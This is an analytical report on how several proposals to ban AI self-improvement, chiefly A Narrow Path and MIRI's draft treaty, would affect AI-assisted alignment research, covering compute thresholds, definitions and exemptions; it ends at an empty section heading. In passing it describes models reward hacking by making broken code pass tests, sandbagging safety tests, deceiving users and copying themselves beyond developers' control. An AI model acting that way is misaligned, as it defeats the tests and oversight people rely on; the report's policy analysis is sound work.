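# How proposals to ban AI self-improvement treat AI-assisted safety research

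## What the plans ban and what AI help with alignment means

Since 2024, several research groups and campaigners have published plans that would stop AI systems from improving AI. They fear that AI systems will build more capable AI systems, that those will do the same, and that people will lose the means to understand or halt the resulting systems. Over the same years, a number of safety researchers and some of the large AI companies have come to rely on AI for part of the work of making AI safe. A rule that keeps AI out of AI development may, read literally, also keep it out of that safety work.

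The conflict between banning AI self-improvement and using AI for safety research matters most in plans for a long halt, because such a halt ends only when research has made progress. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that states might lift their restrictions once the AI safety field has a years-long record of solving its problems, which they expect could take decades. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) calls for at least twenty years without superintelligence and leaves the science of AI under human control to the last of its three phases. The length of both halts depends partly on who may do the research. If AI systems could do most of it well, a short pause might suffice. Scher and colleagues discuss this objection to their draft agreement and grant that automation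 "might work", given far more caution than the field shows today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

Others already build on such help. OpenAI set up a team, since disbanded, to automate alignment research, and Scher and colleagues describe automation as a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. The safety strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses AI alongside human overseers once systems are powerful enough.

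### Terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even in situations its training did not cover. This is difficult because a model's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than from code that developers write line by line. Training sets the model's parameters, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can write a goal into them by hand. Alignment researchers therefore work indirectly, by testing models, studying what happens inside them, and training them again.

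Capability research makes AI systems more able or cheaper to train. Even a discovery that only makes training cheaper puts dangerous systems within reach of more people. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs a large data centre today would need less than half a percent of that computation in five years.

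Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In the legal text of their treaty, Scher and colleagues instead count an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Some writers use the phrase much more loosely. The policy framework annotated in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies it to any situation in which AI speeds up AI development, and by that definition it has already begun. The older picture of a single program rewriting its own code has also lost ground. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, argued that automating research and development was the direct route to runaway progress, and that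 self-transforming agents had no natural role in it. A ban based on the looser definition would reach into the daily work of every large AI company, including its use of coding assistants, which a ban on only the closed loop would leave alone.

### The plans

Four texts supply most of the rules that the later sections examine. The longest is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *A Narrow Path* is a plan for policymakers. *How to Help*, by ControlAI, a group that lobbies elected representatives, refers readers to *A Narrow Path* for the details of the group's policies. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote the essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He argues for what he calls Tool AI, meaning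 AI that stays a controllable instrument because it is not general, autonomous and highly capable all at once.

The remaining text, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets red lines, which can limit what people do with AI or what an AI system does by itself (World Economic Forum, 2025). Scientists from China and the West issued it through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao (Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*).

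| Text | Author | Date | Kind of text | What it bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consensus Statement on Red Lines* | IDAIS | March 2024 | Statement | AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance; four other kinds of behaviour |
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues, for ControlAI's programme | October 2024 | Policy plan | Superintelligence for at least twenty years and, as one condition of that, AIs improving AIs |
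| *Keep The Future Human* | Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Essay | AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once, and superintelligence above all |
| *An International Agreement* | Scher and colleagues, MIRI | November 2025 | Draft treaty | Training above set amounts of computation; research that materially advances toward superintelligence |

The last column shows that the plans ban different kinds of thing. IDAIS and ControlAI target an act, AI improving AI. Aguirre targets a type of system, regardless of who or what builds it. Scher and colleagues restrict the inputs (computation and research), and their limits are the same whether or not AI takes part in the work.

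### Degrees of AI help

In AI-assisted safety research, an AI system does some of the research on making AI safe, under human direction. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work, including choosing and judging the experiments. Much of what laboratories do with AI falls between assisting a programmer and fully replacing a researcher, so it is useful to distinguish five kinds of help.

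A model may write code for a study that a person has designed. The person chooses the question, reads the code or at least its output, and draws the conclusion. A model may also run experiments by starting the jobs, restarting those that crash and tabulating the results. *When AI builds itself*, a paper Anthropic published in June 2026, shows how quickly this skill has improved. On CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were near the maximum score fifteen months later.

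A model can propose a hypothesis or a training method, but nothing happens until somebody acts on the suggestion. Its output has a more direct effect when it is used as data for training another model. The first model may write example answers, grade the other model's answers, or comment on what was wrong with them, often producing more than any person could read.

Finally, agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps without waiting for instructions) may do whole projects. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes one in which Anthropic's models had to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models and two human researchers had about the same amount of time to work on the problem, five to seven days.

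A larger role for AI in research does not always bring more danger. Proposing a research direction looks like senior work but leaves every existing model unchanged, while grading ten thousand answers is routine work that alters the model trained on the grades. A rule based on how large a part AI plays will therefore sort the five kinds of help differently from a rule based on whether AI output changes another AI.

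### How much AI research AI now does

The companies' own figures for 2026 are high, and they measure different things. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's own software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the same figure, while The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher one. For research, the pace matters more than the exact share. According to Anthropic's August risk report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI assistance makes internal research significantly faster, but the company does not yet believe that it doubles the pace. Part of the reason, as The Next Web explains, is that people still review the code, and this review has become the slowest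 step as Claude produces more of it.

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* explains that OpenAI means a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time. The company aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It also counts 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. People still decide what needs doing. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in, according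 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay alongside the announcement, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules.

These numbers cover AI research as a whole, so they don't directly measure how much *safety* research AI does. They do help show how much a ban would disrupt. When *A Narrow Path* came out in October 2024, a rule against AIs improving AIs would have taken away a minor convenience from most laboratories. Two years later, the same rule would force at least two of the leading companies to change much of how they work, and their safety teams would presumably lose the same tools as everyone else.

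### Why making a model safer can count as improving it

Banning AI help with capability research while permitting it for safety research avoids the conflict well enough for some tasks, but in others the two kinds of research involve the same act.

To train a model to stop lying, a developer collects examples or ratings and runs an optimisation process that adjusts the model's parameters. Developers train models to write better software in the same way. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by search or learning methods, expressly including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The definition does not depend on the purpose of the training, so the computation used for honesty training counts toward the treaty's limits like that of any other training run.

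The results of safety research and capabilities research also overlap. Current models are prone to reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well on a task without doing it. For example, a model might make a program pass its tests even though the program still doesn't work. A method that stops this makes the model more trustworthy, but it also makes the model better at programming, so a developer with no interest in safety would pay for it. Studies of how models work internally carry a related risk, because explaining why a model fails can help other developers build one that fails less.

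Another argument is that more capable models may be better research assistants, which gives anyone who wants alignment solved soon a reason to build them. Scher and colleagues warn that the first AI systems with general human-level ability may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that although stronger ones would have a better chance, building them means taking on more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove.

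A rule against "improving" AI is far from a ban on all safety work. Training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs narrows what it will do for its users. A test that detects deception need not change the model under test, and a mathematical proof involves no training. How much safety work the rule covers depends on whether "improve" means raising a system's abilities or making it better in any respect, and IDAIS does not define the word.

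### Four ways a rule can treat AI help

A plan can deal with AI-assisted safety research in four ways, and all of them are familiar from ordinary law.

- An express exemption is a clause that names an activity and permits it despite the ban. Traffic law forbids drivers to pass a red light and then allows ambulances on an emergency call to do so.
- A prohibition by effect is a ban whose wording covers an activity without naming it. United States rules on the export of arms held back private work on cryptography until 1996, because the government classed encryption techniques as a "defense article".
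- A delegated decision is a rule that leaves it to a named body to say whether an activity is allowed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons, except what a new commission found safe to publish.
- Silence is a text that neither names an activity nor has wording that settles whether it is allowed. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons bans their use and their transfer, and has nothing on testing them.

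Scher and colleagues cite the cases of cryptography, atomic data and lasers as precedents in the notes to their treaty.

If a text forbids AI to "improve" AI without defining the word, a strict reader can see a prohibition by effect on honesty training, while a lenient reader can see silence on the matter. The drafters' intentions and the space they had both help show which reading is right. MIRI's *Summary* puts the full treaty report at over fifty pages, with fifteen articles that include definitions, a technical body and a procedure for changing the rules. The scientists in Beijing covered five red lines and a programme for enforcing them in a few hundred words, with two sentences on self-improvement. A gap in such a short statement may mean only that they had no space for the question or could not agree on an answer in two days. The same gap in a treaty is a defect, because inspectors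 and courts would have to fill it.

### The six research tasks

The plans are such different kinds of text that their general wording is hard to compare, so this report looks at how each plan would treat the same six specific tasks. Here, interpretability means the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Features are patterns inside the model that are associated with particular inputs or outputs, such as a pattern that becomes active whenever the text is about a certain city. A model can contain more features than people have time to examine, so researchers use another model to label them.

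- (A) A model writes code for a human-led interpretability study.
- (B) A model labels the features found inside another model.
- (C) A model writes feedback that developers use to train another model to be honest.
- (D) Agents devise, run and check fixes for an alignment failure, and people review the result.
- (E) A model proves a theorem about agents, and nobody trains anything.
- (F) A developer trains a more capable model so that it can do alignment research.

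The tasks differ in what they do to a model as well as in how much of the work AI does. The interpretability code and the feature labels produce knowledge about a model without changing it, although in the labelling task an AI system studies an AI system, with a person perhaps checking a sample. The honesty feedback changes another model's parameters, for a purpose that hardly anyone would object to. When agents repair an alignment failure, humans only review the work at the end. How a plan treats this last task therefore shows what it counts as human approval, and the trouble with code review at Anthropic suggests that such approval could become either very slow or very cursory.

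The theorem is included to test whether a plan overreaches. A plan that forbids it restricts reasoning by AI as well as the building of AI. The more capable model is the opposite case. All the developer's work in that task is capability research by the ordinary definition, and only the intended use belongs to alignment. An exemption for safety research based on purpose alone would allow it, and any company could then keep building stronger systems by promising to use them for alignment work.

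## ControlAI's rule against AI improving AI

In *A Narrow Path*, whether an AI system may help improve another AI depends on how the system was created and how large a part it plays in the work, regardless of the work's purpose. The same test therefore applies whether a company uses a language model to make its next model more honest or to make it better at programming.

According to Wood's *The Narrow Path* (2024), the plan's lead author was Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI. Miotti and colleagues take the danger of extinction as given. In Phase 0, the first of the plan's three phases, countries pass laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. Phase 1 adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those laws. Phase 2 is for developing the science of AI under human control. The rule against AI improving AI belongs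 to Phase 0, so it would apply long before that science exists.

### The condition and its purpose

The policies of Phase 0 serve four safety conditions:

- No AIs improving AIs.
- No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, for instance by copying themselves to computers outside their developers' control.
- No unbounded AIs, meaning none whose abilities developers cannot predict and keep within known limits.
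- A limit on general intelligence, so that no system reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

A regulator could in principle check the last three by examining a finished system. The ban on AIs improving AIs concerns an activity, so a regulator also has to know how a developer did its research and which parts a model did.

The condition has two purposes. The first is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another faster than people can follow. When people do the research, months pass between models, which leaves time to test the new model and to stop development. AI systems doing the same research could shorten that interval until nobody had time for either. The plan aims to keep these feedback loops "slow and supervisable, understandable and manageable by humans". The second purpose is to prevent people from using AI to get around the plan's other limits.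 Otherwise, a group with a licensed, moderately capable model could use it to develop a successor that no regulator would license.

Licences alone would not close that shortcut. The licensing scheme in Phase 0 relies largely on how much computation goes into training a model. A model that spends a month inventing better training methods uses computation for inference (running an already trained model), which adds nothing to any training total. Later developers can then use those methods to reach the same ability with less computation. One reader who commented on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues thought this was the plan's main weakness, because regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms. The ban on AIs improving AIs would solve part of this problem by keeping AI systems out of that research, but people could still do it themselves.

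The condition "No AIs improving AIs" is absolute, but its stated aim seems to allow some improvement of AI by AI, as long as the loop remains slow. The policy that enforces the condition falls between the two, because it bans only a major role for AI in improving AI.

### Found systems

The policy applies to what the plan calls found systems, which are programs found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. In a traditional chess program, the programmer decides what makes a position good and codes that judgement. A programmer who trains a chess network instead writes a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the network wins more games. The trained network is a found system because no person chose the numbers, and nobody can simply read the strategy from them.

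The training procedure is ordinary code that people wrote, so a ban on all software that improves AI would forbid machine learning altogether. Because the rule covers only found systems, developers may still train models and use compilers, databases and other hand-written tools to do so. Miotti and colleagues say they developed the definition for this reason. In their view, it confines the measure to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most innocuous software untouched.

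Taken literally, the definition also covers things nobody considers dangerous, such as a straight line fitted to data. Fitting the line is mathematical optimisation, so the line counts as a found system. AI developers use fitted lines and curves to forecast how much a model will gain from more data, and only the other half of the rule, the test of a major role, could keep such forecasts legal.

Code that a language model has written is harder to classify, because no person wrote it and no optimisation procedure directly produced it. If developers could treat such code as hand-written, they could have a model write a tool and then use the tool to improve other models, with no found system taking part at that stage. The policy probably prevents this, because it covers research and development as well as training itself, and the model would have played a large part in developing the tool.

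### What counts as a major role

Under the policy, no AI may have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". The plan gives examples at both extremes. Programmers may use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, to correct typing errors, and may have an AI write trivial functions, but developers may not have a language model train itself by optimising its own parameters.

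Most of what AI now does in AI research falls between correcting a typo and optimising parameters. These examples are little help in classifying it, because they differ both in how much the AI contributes and in whether it directly changes a model. A regulator could therefore test how much the AI did, or whether its output went into another AI. The word "research" is a reason not to rely on the second test alone, because research normally comes before anybody changes a model.

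A test of how much the AI did is hard to apply because the answer depends on what is counted. Claude's part in Anthropic's software is plainly major by volume of code, but people there may still have the larger part if what counts is choosing the work and judging the result. The length of a piece of code can also be a poor measure of its importance. A function that starts many training runs with different settings and keeps the best result seems trivial, because it is a few lines long and any competent programmer could write it, but its only use is to improve a model.

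Companies would want to know what the rule forbids, because the penalties are severe. Under the plan, regulators could shut down training runs or entire projects, permanently revoke licences and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Engineers who face prosecution over the meaning of "major", including those on safety teams, will probably use far less AI help than might count as major. The rule might therefore discourage more AI help than it is meant to forbid.

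### How the rule reaches safety research

The condition, the major-role test and the examples do not mention safety or alignment research, and none of them depends on the developer's intent. The rule therefore has no express exemption for such research. This leaves open whether the rule forbids AI-assisted alignment work by its effect or simply does not address it.

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop making false claims, so it has a language model mark the chatbot's dishonest answers and trains the chatbot on those marks. Both models are found systems. The marking model's judgements determine how the chatbot's parameters change, so its role is hard to call minor. In the ordinary sense of the words, this work is development, and a chatbot that makes fewer false claims is improved. Each part of the rule therefore applies, and a developer who read it literally would have to use human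 markers instead.

Because the rule covers research as well as development, it may apply to work done before the training itself. If a language model did most of the analysis in a study of why chatbots deceive people, and the study led to a better training method, the model would arguably have had a major role in research on improving AIs. The rule would apply less clearly to a study that only described the problem. The two kinds of study are hard to tell apart in advance, since researchers often learn how a finding can be used only after they have made it.

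There are good reasons to leave purpose out of such a rule. One of the condition's two aims is to stop people determined to get past safety limits, and those people would readily describe their work as alignment research. Inspectors can examine logs and code, but a developer's motives are much harder to establish. The drawback is that such a rule can't treat a safety team more leniently because its motives are honest.

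The best case for a more lenient reading is that "improving" here means only making AI more capable. Both aims of the condition concern capability, and training a model to be honest neither sets off an intelligence explosion nor gets anyone past a limit on the model's abilities. The other three conditions also restrict what systems can do. It would also be odd for a group that aims to prevent extinction to forbid training honest models. Under this reading, a developer could have one language model grade another's honesty without breaking the rule.

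However, the rule's wording does not contain that limit. The test refers to "improving AIs" without saying in what respect, and the example of a model that optimises its own parameters has no exception for a model that does so to become safer. When a critic objected that the condition was too burdensome, Miotti and colleagues replied that it covered only certain kinds of system. They did not say that it exempted safety training, although such an exemption would have reduced the burden considerably. On balance, the text supports the broad reading, under which the rule is a prohibition by effect on much AI-assisted alignment work. The condition's purpose supports the narrow reading, and a regulator with some discretion might follow it.

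Even on the narrow reading, part of alignment research would still be banned. For instance, an AI system that played a major role in developing a fix for reward hacking would also be improving another system's ability to program. To show that safety training had not changed a model's abilities, a regulator would need to test the model before and after, and the results would be unreliable if the model sandbagged, or did worse on a test than it could.

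### The dispute over the rule

Objections to the rule came as soon as ControlAI announced the plan in October 2024. One reader told Miotti and colleagues that the condition was not worth including in a safety plan. The reader argued that it dealt with few dangers the other three conditions did not already cover, and that it would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The reader preferred a plan with a lower safety tax (the burden that a safety measure adds to building AI) that kept the other three conditions and relied more on reactive policy.

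How much the rule adds to the other three conditions depends on how fast AI could improve AI. The others would catch a dangerous system only if somebody tested it in time. If each new model took months to build, timely testing would be feasible, and a separate ban on AI doing the research would add little. If a developer's models could produce several generations within weeks, a test might come too late, and stopping the process earlier would be safer. Evidence from 2026 does not settle how fast AI could improve AI. The research speed-up that Anthropic reported in August is significant but well short of an intelligence explosion.

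The objection that the rule must be either too strict or too weak is more serious, because it applies however fast AI improves. If regulators count ordinary use of a coding assistant as a major role, they take away a tool that nearly every AI developer uses, and the industry will fight the law. If they count a role as minor whenever a person has looked over the result, companies can continue almost as before. Companies would have good reason to dispute each borderline case, and they know far more about their own research than regulators do.

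Miotti and colleagues asked the critic whether the condition still seemed too onerous given that the Phase 0 policy covers only found systems, not human-written code. The critic replied that nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, run on parameters found by methods such as gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps to reduce a model's errors. If so, the critic said, the rule was "still fairly onerous". The discussion contains no further reply from Miotti and colleagues.

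The rejoinder seems right. Found systems are a small part of all software, as the authors say, but the critic was worried about AI research, where the assistants people most want to use are language models. Even a complete list of found systems would not answer the original objection that nobody can say how much those programs are allowed to do, because the definition only determines which programs the rule covers.

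Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* records another complaint about the plan's definitions. In June 2025 Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined all six of its policies for a policy hackathon, a short competition to find weaknesses in the plan. The project began by correcting vague definitions and judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. The summary does not identify the vague definitions, and a hackathon entry is weak evidence. The project goes further than ControlAI's rule by calling for a moratorium on developing general AI systems until the tools for analysing existing ones catch up. Regulators would not have to separate major from minor roles, since they would stop the development whoever was doing it. Developers would lose more, but the moratorium might be easier to enforce.

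### Where the plan expects safety knowledge to come from

If AI systems are allowed to do little of the research, people have to do it, and ControlAI's plan gives them time and institutions. Phase 1 includes an international alignment project called GUARD. In Phase 2, Miotti and colleagues want safe-by-design AI engineering and a robust "science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement). Engineers can set a safe limit for a boiler because they can measure pressure and know how much the metal will bear. Nobody can yet measure an AI system's intelligence in comparable units, or reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. With such a science, developers could show that a system was safe before building it.

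Soon after the plan came out, Miotti discussed a science of intelligence for about twenty minutes and self-improving AI for less than six in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024).

The outline of Phase 2 assigns this task to "humanity", with no part for AI, and does not lift the ban on AIs improving AIs. Phase 0 is supposed to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, and Phase 2 can begin as soon as a stable international system is in place, so much of the new science would presumably be done under the ban. AI systems could still help in small ways, and could do more in work not aimed at improving an AI. The plan trades faster alignment research for keeping AI systems out of the loop it treats as dangerous.

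One reader of the announcement suggested adding a phase to augment human intelligence. People with greater mental abilities might do the research faster, and no AI would have to take a major role. The idea fits the rule well, but augmenting human intelligence is also an unsolved scientific problem.

The policy also would not prevent an AI from taking a major role in improving other AIs if it were not a found system. If Phase 2 succeeded, engineers might be able to build capable AI of this kind from parts that people had designed and understood, with little or no optimisation. Miotti and colleagues do not draw this conclusion in their summary, and intelligence explosions could in principle start from hand-written systems too. But the definition of a found system suggests that they mainly distrust programs whose workings nobody designed.

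### The rule in ControlAI's later campaign

ControlAI's public campaign has since concentrated on superintelligence. In October 2025, Miotti called in *Time* magazine for a global movement to prohibit superintelligent AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (February 2026), he argues for a global ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. The episode's notes include nothing about AI that improves AI, which had its own segment in the 2024 interview.

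A ban on systems that can overpower humans restricts safety research much less. A developer could have one chatbot grade another's honesty, or have agents look for flaws in a model. The ban would affect this work only if a system in the project came near the forbidden level, regardless of who had a major role.

ControlAI may still support the older rule despite this change of emphasis. Campaign messages are short, and a ban on superintelligence is easier to explain to a legislator than a definition of found systems. ControlAI's *How to Help* also still relies on *A Narrow Path* for policy details, including the condition. Enacting only the campaign's demand would leave most AI-assisted alignment research legal, but enacting Phase 0 as written would put much of it at risk.

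## MIRI's limits on training and capability research

In the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues limit how much computation developers may use to train a model and which research anyone may do. The agreement has no equivalent of ControlAI's test of whether AI plays a major role. A safety team could therefore use AI for as much of a permitted study as it likes, but could not do forbidden research even without AI.

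The draft restricts both computation and research because progress in one could make up for a limit on the other. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so they limit training by computation instead.

### The training limits

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer carries out. Developers may use up to 10²² FLOP in a training run without reporting it. They must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get approval, and the draft prohibits larger runs. It also prohibits post-training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial large-scale training, and it includes all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Safety researchers mostly study and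 modify existing models, so they would usually face this lower limit.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would leave these models in use, partly because anyone can download many of them and no government could recall the copies. It would only prohibit heavy modifications. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would prohibit repeating its training run.

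An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would manage it day to day. For a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to give the technical body all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

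Small laboratories could avoid most of this. The draft lets anyone keep computing clusters equivalent to at most 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to what a well-funded university laboratory has. MIRI estimates that it would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Under Article II, the parties must assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. This would apply even to an alignment team that exceeded them to make a model safer. The possible responses range from sanctions to, as a last resort, military action against the facility.

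### How much safety training fits under the limits

A common rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean in practice. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or part of a word:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, process the token. The other four calculate how each parameter should change.

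Suppose a safety team wants to make an existing model with 70 billion parameters more honest by training it on a million example conversations of a thousand tokens each. Training on these billion tokens would take 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the team could do this on 16 H100 chips in under eight hours, and would not have to report it. Training on a trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times the limit for post-training.

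| Safety data for a 70-billion-parameter model | Computation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | No report needed |
| 24 billion tokens | about 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins |
| 238 billion tokens | about 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training begins |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limits allow fewer training tokens for larger models, which are often the ones whose behaviour safety researchers most want to correct. For a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token, monitoring begins at 1.7 billion tokens and the ban at 17 billion.

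Researchers often train the same model many times with different settings to find out which work best. Article II treats a large-scale search of this kind as a training run. Twenty-four versions of the billion-token run would use about 10²² FLOP in total, so a team comparing that many versions might need approval from both governments even though each version is far below the threshold.

The definition is less clear about whether computation by a second model counts. If another 70-billion-parameter model reads and grades the billion tokens, it uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Counting the grader would increase the total by a third. That makes no difference to the small run, but it could push a run already near a threshold over it.

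The technical body can change the thresholds, subject to a veto by either government. If the body thinks waiting would be a security risk, its Director-General can change them immediately for thirty days. The limits on a safety team could therefore tighten in the middle of a project if, for instance, better algorithms made small training runs more dangerous.

### Exceptions and approved techniques

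A clause in Article IV comes closest to expressly exempting safety work. It lets the technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that the Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs in the monitored range. The clause does not mention the separate limit on post-training, but the power to permit larger runs presumably covers exceptions to that limit too.

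A safety evaluation tests whether a model is dangerous. Most evaluations only run the model, so they would need no exception from an article about training. Some involve training, such as when researchers train a copy of a model on harmful tasks to learn what a malicious user could get it to do. The exception is useful for large evaluations that involve training.

Training a model to be honest is not an evaluation, so a large run for that purpose would need the Director-General to consider it safe, which makes it a delegated decision. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the exceptions more broadly, as covering specialised training for "narrow safety or medical purposes", so the authors may have meant more than testing. But MIRI calls the summary informal and very abbreviated, and correcting the behaviour of a general-purpose assistant may not count as a narrow purpose.

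Article IV also limits every training run above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Inspectors would check the training code against the list. Scher and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

New alignment methods would be unfamiliar too. A team could try one in a small run without permission, but would have to get it onto the list before testing it on a larger scale. This could delay useful work, because a method that corrects a small model may fail on a larger one. The technical body would also have a reason to refuse any method that made models more capable as well as safer, since every developer could use it once it was listed.

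### What counts as Restricted Research

Article VIII limits research because the limits on training would gradually become less effective if people kept finding ways to do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could come with little warning.

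The article restricts only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds. Two concern the design and manufacture of AI chips, and a third covers ways to train models outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds. The fourth, which matters most for alignment, covers better methods for training general-purpose systems, if those methods would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligent performance or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed.

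A method that makes chatbots more honest would rarely do either. A fix for reward hacking is harder to classify, since it may also make a model better at programming. The words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave room for modest side effects like this. But the authors' notes are stricter. Under them, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which could include a study that explained why models fail. Only the articles would bind states, but officials would probably consult the notes in doubtful cases.

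Article VIII also permits and encourages research on specific applications. Its examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, but not safety research. Most alignment research would not qualify as application-specific, since it studies general-purpose systems. It would be legal unless it met the general test for restriction, but the article would not explicitly encourage it as it does drug discovery.

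A Research Controls division within the technical body would sort all Restricted Research into two classes. People could continue Controlled Research if they let the division monitor and review it. Nobody could do Banned Research, and states could not fund, teach or publish it. The article gives no criterion for deciding which class research belongs in. It lets researchers ask the division where the boundaries lie and request changes to them, so an alignment team could get an answer before starting a project.

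The ban on publication could affect even a survey of other people's work. In September 2026, MIRI's own governance team published *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, which reviews when reward hacking happens and how developers counter it. If the division put some of those methods in the Banned class, sharing such a review could become an offence.

The article requires states to prevent Banned Research by "any entity" in their jurisdiction and makes no exception for work done by AI, so a company could not avoid the ban by giving a forbidden project to AI agents. The article does not prohibit agents from doing alignment research that a person could lawfully do.

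Safety researchers would still face considerable supervision. Article IX allows interviews with people who work in areas adjacent to Restricted Research, checks on where they are employed, and auditors inside selected organisations. These measures would probably apply to alignment researchers who study the largest models. The article also requires each state to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. A team that found a cheaper way to train models while investigating a safety problem could report it there, but might not be allowed to publish it.

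### Where the November draft mentions alignment

None of the fifteen articles mentions alignment research. Article II defines training runs, dangerous AI activities and several kinds of computer chip, but not safety research. Article XIII lets the technical body test models from declared training runs, mainly to decide whether the thresholds need to change.

The notes on Article XIII suggest that inspectors could examine training data to make sure nobody is training models for dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. The agreement would thus let a safety team use an existing model as a researcher but might not let the team train a better one. Training a model specifically for alignment research would hardly solve this, because designing experiments and coding them take much the same skills in alignment as in capability research.

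Alignment research does appear by name in Appendix C, which describes how the world might reach the agreement and eventually leave it. In the fifth of its six stages, after the agreement has taken effect, the world works on the problems it must solve before anyone can safely develop superintelligence, and alignment research is the first one listed. The appendix calls this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and does not discuss whether AI may help with the work.

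The appendix shows that the authors want people to do alignment research during the halt, and it gives their reasons for not relying on AI to do it quickly. Neither point is a rule about AI assistance, and the articles contain no such rule. The articles affect AI-assisted alignment research only when a project needs a large training run or comes close to Restricted Research, and the technical body then has to decide.

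### The broader research ban in the book's treaty

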